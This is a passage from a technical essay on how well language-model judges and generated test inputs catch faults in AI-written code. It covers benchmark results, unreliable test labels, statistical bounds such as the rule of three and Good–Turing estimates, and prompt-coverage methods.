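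The best recent evidence suggests that frontier models still struggle to judge code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked AI coding agents to make a series of changes to open-source Python projects and checked each change with hidden tests. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then reviewed 2,180 of the resulting implementations. Each wrong implementation had a correct counterpart, written by the same model for the same request.

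The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. No reviewer's balanced accuracy was above about 58%.

These mistakes were unusually hard to find because the agents that made them had already tested their work and reported it as finished. Ordinary faulty programs would probably be easier to spot. The reviewers also judged whole implementations, whereas a TRAILS judge sees one output at a time, so the result is only weak evidence of how well frontier models would judge outputs.

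Smaller models also do worse outside contests. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the models used with TRAILS, judged its own programs. Its balanced accuracy was 74.4% on LiveCodeBench's contest problems but 58.3% on BigCodeBench's library-based tasks. It accepted 71.7% of its BigCodeBench programs, although only 40.2% passed the tests.

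Occasional false rejections do little harm when an agent can revise its work. Cuadron and Gupta also tested what happens when a checker wrongly tells an agent that correct work has failed. The agent then tries to repair the work, and about 98% of these unnecessary repairs left it correct. Wrongly rejecting one correct result in ten reduced the share of projects completed by at most 2 percentage points, but wrongly rejecting half of the correct results cancelled most of the benefit of having a checker.

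In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on Meta's own software, which contains hundreds of millions of lines of code. They had models write tests for risky code changes and looked for tests that passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Such a failure can reveal a bug, but it can also result from an intended change in behaviour. Fixed rules and several LLM judges ranked the failures, and people decided which to report.

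Engineers received 41 reports and confirmed eight (19.5%) as bugs. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures. An engineer could answer each of the other reports within a few minutes, because they only had to say whether a change in behaviour was expected.

The judges cut the number of failures people had to review by about 70%. When they dismissed a failure as a false alarm, they were right more than 98% of the time. But as Becker and colleagues point out, a judge that dismissed every failure would have been right about as often, because almost all the failures were false alarms. Meta's method also relies on an older, mostly working version of the program, which the user of a newly generated program doesn't have.

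### How reliable the labels are

All the benchmark results above depend on labels, and most labels come from tests. A program is labelled correct if it passes the tests, even if it would fail on another input. EvalPlus, the 2023 project that produced HumanEval+, showed that faulty programs could pass the original HumanEval tests.

In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*, Usami, Hara and colleagues had two models write 512 programs for 64 HumanEval+ tasks. By their counts, 489 programs passed the original tests, but 32 of those failed the expanded ones. Using only the original tests would therefore have mislabelled at least 6.5% of the programs that passed them.

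Labelling mistakes make a good judge look worse than it is. If 6.5% of the programs labelled correct are faulty, a perfect judge would appear to reject 6.5% of correct programs.

Tests can be weaker still. In CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real projects, Crupi and colleagues found nine Java tasks whose tests passed an empty function and another 17 whose tests passed a function that only returned a fixed value such as 0. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports 6,973 changes to the web framework Django that had passed their tests. A later evaluation, SWE-ABS, rejected 1,162 of them (16.7%).

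Labels can also mark correct programs as incorrect. Usami and colleagues found that HumanEval+'s own reference solution for one task gave wrong answers on seven of the 788 added inputs. In another task, some programs failed because they treated 1.0 as an integer and the reference did not. Whether those programs are wrong depends on how one reads the specification, as with the rounding of halves in `rounded_avg`.

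The experiment mainly tested a common shortcut, in which a model writes a program together with its own tests and keeps the program if it passes them. Across all 512 attempts, this rule accepted 370 programs, of which 24 failed the expanded tests. It rejected 111 programs that passed the expanded tests. Some of these were rejected only because their tests imported the program from a file that didn't exist. Supplying the missing file reduced the wrong rejections to 77.

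An accepted program was therefore correct 93.5% of the time. Accepting every program would have done almost as well, because 89% of all attempts were correct. The rule's MCC was only 0.22.

In two of the attempts, the model's tests required `rounded_avg(1, 2)` to return both `'0b1'` and `'0b10'`, so no deterministic program could pass them.

### What nobody has measured

No published study has tested the whole procedure with a frontier model as the judge. TRAILS used mid-sized open models without reasoning, and the recent studies of frontier models had them judge or compare programs instead of individual outputs. Frontier models would probably judge outputs more accurately, but nobody knows by how much.

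The results for TRAILS also come only from contest problems, which have detailed descriptions and clear right answers. There are no comparable results for programs that change files, use a database or implement a vague request.

The published scores also don't separate faults that the inputs never triggered from wrong outputs that the judge approved. Tambon and Papadakis describe examples of missed faults but don't report how often each kind occurred. Researchers could measure this by running a reference solution on the same inputs and comparing every output with the judge's verdict. If the inputs never triggered most of the missed faults, a better judge would help little.

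## Bugs on inputs that were never run

Even a perfect judge cannot catch a fault that no tested input triggers. The risk of missing a fault depends on how often the generated inputs trigger it, and on whether the generator can produce such inputs at all.

### How many inputs a rare fault needs

Suppose a share p of the generated inputs trigger the fault, and the judge flags a wrong output with probability q. One input then detects the fault with probability pq. If the inputs are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − pq)^n, so the chance of detecting it at least once is

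1 − (1 − pq)^n.

The table applies this to a fault that affects one generated input in a thousand.

| Inputs | Perfect judge | Judge that catches half of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| Inputs needed for a 95% chance | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Tambon and Papadakis allowed at most nine inputs per program, which is enough for a common fault. If 30% of inputs trigger the fault, a perfect judge catches it 96% of the time. If only one input in a thousand triggers it, even a perfect judge catches it less than 1% of the time.

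Running thousands of inputs can also produce many false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs will flag about 150 of 2,995 outputs from a correct program.

When p is zero, the formula gives zero however many tests are run. Suppose a generator picks n at random and adds a random non-negative amount to get m. It never produces a pair with n above m, so the faulty `rounded_avg` would pass a million of its tests.

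### What clean runs rule out

In reverse, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a program that passed every test. A program that fails on a share θ of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − θ)^n, assuming a perfect judge. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for θ gives the bound at 95% confidence. After nine passed tests, the bound is about 28%, or 57% if the judge catches only half of the wrong outputs.

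For larger n, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. It works because ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. A thousand runs without a failure therefore rule out, at the 95% level, failure rates above about 0.3%.

To be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about 4.6 million runs without a failure, according to *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990). The inputs for those runs must be drawn the way users would choose them.

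These limits apply only to the kinds of input the tester sampled. Three clean runs in one scenario are still consistent with a failure rate of 63% in that scenario, and with no runs the rate could be 100%. If a share w of real calls uses kinds of input that were never tested, the program's overall error rate could be as high as w even if it makes no errors on other inputs.

A program that works on many inputs can still fail on nearby ones. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) cites Rushby's explanation that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because physical behaviour is continuous, whereas software's behaviour can change abruptly from one input to the next. For example, the faulty `rounded_avg` returns the correct result on (5, 5) but crashes on (6, 5).

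### Estimating what testing has not found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next insect belongs to a new species as

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of insects caught and f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. To see why, take one insect out of the sample. Its species is missing from the rest of the sample only if the ecologists caught that species once. The share of such insects therefore indicates how often a new catch brings a new species.

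Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to fuzzing. In his main example, an input's species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether it causes a crash. He ran the fuzzer AFL on a program that decodes JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so any crash would have been a new species. The estimate therefore also served as an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

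The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and failures that the tester can recognise. Suppose a tester runs the faulty `rounded_avg` on nine pairs with n at most m, and groups inputs into species by the lines they execute. All nine inputs belong to one species, so no species was seen exactly once and the estimate is zero. That may be right for a generator that never makes n larger than m, but it is badly wrong for people who call the function with n larger than m.

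Both the rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate assume that each input is an independent draw from the same source. Inputs listed by a model don't meet this assumption, because each one can depend on those already written and the model is usually prompted for unusual cases. After TRAILS removes duplicates, each set of executed lines also occurs exactly once within a scenario, so the Good–Turing estimate would be 100%, however thorough the tests were.

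*SpecForge* (2026), a paper on improving coding agents, also warns that model-written inputs can cluster around similar patterns and miss edge cases. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes a way to make a model's text more varied. Compared with ordinary sampling, this method improved branch coverage by 12.89% on a library that checks email addresses and by 5.14% on one that converts colour codes.

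Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, estimate what such repetition costs. If one test exposes a fault with probability p and the tests' results have correlation ρ, their approximate limit on detection, even with infinitely many tests, is

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

With p at 10% and ρ at 0.1, for example, detection never exceeds 65%. They ran randomly generated inputs on incorrect programs for 1,840 contest problems, and the detection rate did level off below 100%. Correlation may not be the whole explanation, because detection would also appear to level off if some programs fail only on inputs the generator almost never produces.

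### Generated inputs and real use

Users mainly want to know how often a program will fail in practice, and its failure rate on generated inputs may be a poor estimate of that. Suppose the program fails when n is larger than m. A tester who covers scenarios evenly might include such inputs in a third of all tests, while users supply them once in a thousand calls. The tester would find the fault easily, but the failure rate in the tests would be far higher than the rate users see. With a generator that never makes n larger than m, the tester would miss the fault and underestimate how often the program fails.

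*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to users instead of a fuzzer. If n encounters are collected from people trying out a program, and s defects appear exactly once, then s/n estimates the chance that another user will meet a defect that testing has not revealed. The estimate needs no assumptions about how people use the program, because their behaviour has already determined how often each defect appears.

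The estimate s/n, which they describe as an upper bound, is one only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at or above the true figure in only 53% of samples.

Every encounter in that simulation involved a bug, so a developer who wants to estimate the share of users who will meet a new bug would also have to count the users who met none. The method also requires a count of how many users each bug affected. Ordinary bug trackers don't provide this, because most users never report a bug and many bugs appear there only once. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated data. Someone who has just received a program from a model has no such records, but could collect them during early use.

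### A scenario that the model rarely listed

Tambon and Papadakis describe a faulty program that TRAILS accepted because none of its inputs triggered the fault. The function, `beautifulSubstrings`, must count the substrings of a string s that have equally many vowels and consonants and for which the product of the two counts is divisible by a number k. The program mishandles only substrings that begin after the first character of s. For s = "bba" and k = 1, it returns 0, but the right answer is 1 because "ba" qualifies.

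The models' scenarios were usually about the length of s and the size of k. Few runs produced a scenario about where a substring begins, and the tests missed the fault in runs without one. When a run included such an input, the judge generally marked the output as wrong. Methods that only read the code also didn't help much, because their reasoning almost never used such an example.

This differs from the case where TRAILS listed the right scenario but discarded its inputs because they crashed, because here nothing in the specification points to the scenario. The specification of `rounded_avg` gives the rule about -1 its own sentence, but there is no reason for a description of `beautifulSubstrings` to mention that a substring may begin in the middle of the string.

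### Whether a model overlooks the same cases twice

A model that leaves out the check in `rounded_avg` might also leave out tests where n is greater than m. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software written by AI agents, explains that if a program and its tests come from the same misunderstanding, the program passes the tests even though both are wrong. Having a second agent write the tests without seeing the first agent's work may not be enough, because two copies of one model have the same training. The paper leaves open whether the second agent needs to be a different model.

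Most of the evidence concerns complete tests, in which the expected output can be wrong as well as the input. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write ten programs per task, then kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests. As mentioned at the beginning, models caught fewer faults when they wrote tests from faulty code. Step-by-step reasoning did not prevent the drop. Even tests written without the code missed three quarters of the faults, but that figure doesn't show whether the inputs or the expected outputs caused the misses.

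A result from Ma and colleagues better isolates the effect of the inputs. LiveCodeBench uses models to help generate test inputs, but gets the expected outputs from correct programs. The researchers submitted model-written programs that had passed those tests to LeetCode, a programming website with its own tests. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Most likely, LiveCodeBench's inputs had missed these faults.

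That doesn't prove that models overlook the same cases when they write programs and tests. Ma and colleagues also found that model-written tests missed human-written faults much more often than model-written faults. If shared blind spots were the main problem, one might expect the tests to miss model-written faults more often. The researchers think models write tests for the kinds of mistakes models make. But the human-written faults may have been harder to trigger.

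To test whether a model's programs and inputs share a blind spot, researchers could have two models each write programs and inputs for the same tasks, then run each model's inputs on both models' faulty programs. If a model's inputs triggered fewer faults in its own programs than the other model's inputs did, that would be good evidence that they do. Until someone runs this experiment, it is safer to get at least some inputs from a different model, as with the comparison programs discussed earlier.

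### Why running every line is not enough

If a tester runs the faulty `rounded_avg` only on pairs with n at most m, line coverage is 100%, as the first section showed, and the agreement score is 1.0. Branch coverage, which also requires the program to take each side of every decision, is also 100%. The only decision is whether the loop continues or ends, and the input (1, 5) makes it do both.

With the same inputs, the correct version never runs its line `return -1`, and a coverage tool would report this. Coverage therefore reveals the untested scenario only in the program that handles it correctly.

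Mutation testing has the same weakness. It makes small changes to a program, such as replacing `m + 1` with `m`, and checks whether the tests detect them. The pair (1, 5) exposes that change, but no small change to the faulty version reveals that a whole rule is missing.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) supports this explanation. When models wrote tests from correct code, higher coverage correlated at least moderately with finding more bugs. But coverage measured on faulty code did not predict well whether the tests would find the bug.

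This suggests a low-effort check for a tester with one candidate program. The tester can have another model write a second program from the specification, run the same inputs on it and see which lines they never reach. If the second program contains the line `return -1` and no input reaches it, the tester needs to add a pair with n above m. The second program can be incorrect, as long as it includes the rule that the candidate left out.

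### Prompt coverage

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, the paper that supplied the faulty `rounded_avg`, measures instead how much of the specification a set of tests covers. The method of Tambon and colleagues uses a model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the model's next word:

1. A simple parser splits the specification into requirements.
2. A model reads the specification and one test, and the researchers record how likely it is to answer that the test follows from the specification. The less likely this answer is, the greater the model's "surprise".
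3. They repeat the measurement while *spotlighting* one requirement, which means increasing the attention that the model pays to it.
4. If the model's surprise falls by more than a small margin, the test covers that requirement.

In symbols, a test T covers requirement Rᵢ when

H(T | Rᵢ spotlighted) − H(T | R) < τ,

where H is the surprise, R is the whole specification and τ is zero or slightly below. The prompt coverage of a set of tests is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

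If a requirement receives less than 10% of the model's attention, spotlighting scales up the requirement's attention weights towards that level. A requirement with 2% would end up with about 9%.

For `rounded_avg`, the parser extracts three requirements: averaging the integers, rounding and converting the result, and returning -1 when n is greater than m. The tests with (1, 5) and (7, 13) cover the first two, and only (7, 5) covers the third. Without the (7, 5) test, prompt coverage is two thirds, and the tester can see which requirement still needs a test.

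A test can cover a requirement without testing it well. The tests (1, 5) and (7, 13) both count as covering the rounding requirement, but their averages are 3 and 10, so neither needs rounding. The tests in this experiment included expected outputs, so someone with only inputs would have to adapt the method. The method also needs a model whose attention the user can read and change.

The researchers first checked whether prompt coverage is associated with fault detection. For three tests on HumanEval+, they estimated that covering all of the requirements instead of none raised the chance of detecting a fault by 39 percentage points when Qwen2.5-Coder measured the coverage, and by 15 when Gemma3 did. On LiveCodeBench, the increases were 7 and 9 points. The effect shrank as the number of tests grew.

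They then used coverage to guide new tests. GPT-4.1-nano wrote more tests for 88 faulty programs from HumanEval+ and 68 from LiveCodeBench whose faults an initial set of tests had missed. In one condition, the model was given the faulty program with the unexecuted lines marked, and in the other, the specification with the uncovered requirements marked. The table shows what happened to each fault.

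| Benchmark and guide | Never triggered | Triggered but not detected | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, code coverage | 34 | 38 | 16 |
| HumanEval+, prompt coverage | 7 | 38 | 43 |
| LiveCodeBench, code coverage | 33 | 19 | 16 |
| LiveCodeBench, prompt coverage | 16 | 13 | 39 |

On HumanEval+, tests guided by prompt coverage triggered 92.0% of the faults but detected only 48.9%. For 38 of the 45 undetected faults, the model had found an input that triggered the fault but failed to state the correct output. On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, the inputs failed to trigger 16 of the 29 undetected faults.

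Code coverage did worse on both benchmarks, but this may be partly because the model saw the faulty program only in that condition. Earlier experiments showed that faulty code misleads models. A third condition, with the specification but no marks, would have shown how much the marks helped.

Hamidi and colleagues found an even larger gap between triggering and detecting. Their high-coverage tests triggered about a third of the hard faults but detected only 1% to 2%. They then kept the inputs that triggered a fault and had models write new expected results from the specification, without showing them the code. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. But it rose only for tests chosen by mutation testing and didn't change for the other two kinds, which is odd because the new expected results should have affected those tests too.

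In both studies, judgement failed because the expected output was wrong or missing. A judge that checks the program's actual output has a different task and may do better, especially if it is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-nano. The 92.0% is therefore a better guide than the 48.9% to what generated inputs could achieve in the procedure described here, though it covers only short functions with clearly stated rules.

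### Scenarios or random inputs

Testers have long argued about whether *partition testing*, which divides inputs into scenarios and tests each one, finds more faults than the same number of random tests. Partition testing does better, for example, when K scenarios are equally common and the program always fails in one and never in the others. One test per scenario is then certain to find the fault, while K random tests find it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^K. That probability is 68% for four scenarios and falls towards 63% as K grows.

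In less tidy cases, the advantage almost disappears. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos simulated programs with 25 scenarios, most with low failure rates and a few with high ones, and found little difference between the two methods. According to Hamlet and Taylor, 32 random tests did as well as 25 tests, one per scenario. When they varied the simulation's assumptions, random testing remained at least 80% as effective. If random inputs are easier to produce, running a few more would make up the difference.

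Hamlet and Taylor concluded that scenarios help only when they direct extra tests to places where failures are likely. The scenarios for `rounded_avg` do this. If users put the larger number first once in a thousand calls, nine random calls have a 0.9% chance of triggering the fault, while one test with n greater than m always triggers it. Hamlet and Taylor expected specifications to be particularly useful for finding such "missing logic", which they describe as the most common programming mistake.

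Testing each scenario in proportion to its share of real use is never worse than random testing. If scenario i has share wᵢ and failure rate θᵢ, the probability that none of the n tests reveals a failure is the product of the terms (1 − θᵢ)^(nwᵢ). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, this is at most (1 − θ)^n, the probability for random testing with overall failure rate θ. But with nine tests, a scenario that makes up 0.1% of use gets none. To find rare faults, testers have to test rare scenarios much more often than users encounter them.

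*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how long choosing each input can take before random testing becomes more efficient. In this procedure, random inputs are quick to generate and run, but the judge has to be called separately for every output. That favours a few well-chosen inputs, unless a script can do most of the checking.

Even when scenarios are good at finding faults, passing them proves little about reliability. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing one test in each of 100 scenarios supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. Someone who needs an estimate of reliability should also run random inputs that resemble real use.

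### Ways to reach the missing inputs

The simplest remedy for a missing scenario is to ask the model again. If one run in ten lists the scenario that `beautifulSubstrings` needs, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent runs would list it. Runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent, so using different models makes sense. *CodeSpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing precise specifications, combined inputs from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max for this reason. The inputs covered 96.3% of statements and 93.6% of branches, but these figures don't show how much the second and third models added.

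Checking the specification sentence by sentence also takes little compute and doesn't require access to a model's attention. For each sentence, a model could look for an input on which a program that didn't implement the sentence would return the wrong output. The input (7, 5) would work for the sentence about -1, and a pair whose average ends in .5 would work for the sentence about rounding. This method is weakest for scenarios that no sentence mentions, like the one in `beautifulSubstrings`.

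Testing many random inputs can cover cases that nobody thought of. For `beautifulSubstrings`, only 14 strings of one to three letters can be made from "a" and "b", and "bba" is one of them. Models can also write small programs that generate such inputs. In *HarnessLLM* (2025), a model trained to write tests wrote these generators more often when the faulty program was mostly correct and its bug was hard to find.

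*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka and Tanaka, 2025) compared tests that check a property on many generated inputs with tests that use individually chosen inputs. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote both kinds for 16 HumanEval problems. The property tests were good at finding slow programs and unexpected edge cases, and the others at finding particular boundaries and special patterns, so it is worth using both. A script can look for crashes, broken properties and disagreements with another program, and send only those cases to the judge, which avoids thousands of calls.

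Symbolic execution would find the fault in `rounded_avg`, because it explores different paths through the code. One path skips the loop entirely, and reaching it requires n above m. But suppose a model had written the function without a loop:

```python
def rounded_avg(n, m):
    return bin(round((n + m) / 2))
```

This version returns `'0b110'` on (7, 5). It has only one path, so symbolic execution can cover it without trying a pair where n is greater than m.

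A tester can also read the code and add inputs for the parts that look risky. Hamlet and Taylor proposed this as "suspicion testing", with extra tests for code that came from an inexperienced programmer, had failed before or made someone uneasy. A model that reads the code may instead treat the code's mistakes as correct behaviour. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

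Much of that harm comes from wrong expected outputs, and this procedure doesn't use expected outputs. A model can therefore read the code to suggest extra inputs, as long as the judge doesn't see the code and the inputs from the specification are kept. In the experiment by Tambon and colleagues, tests guided by the code found four faults on HumanEval+ and five on LiveCodeBench that tests guided by the specification missed.
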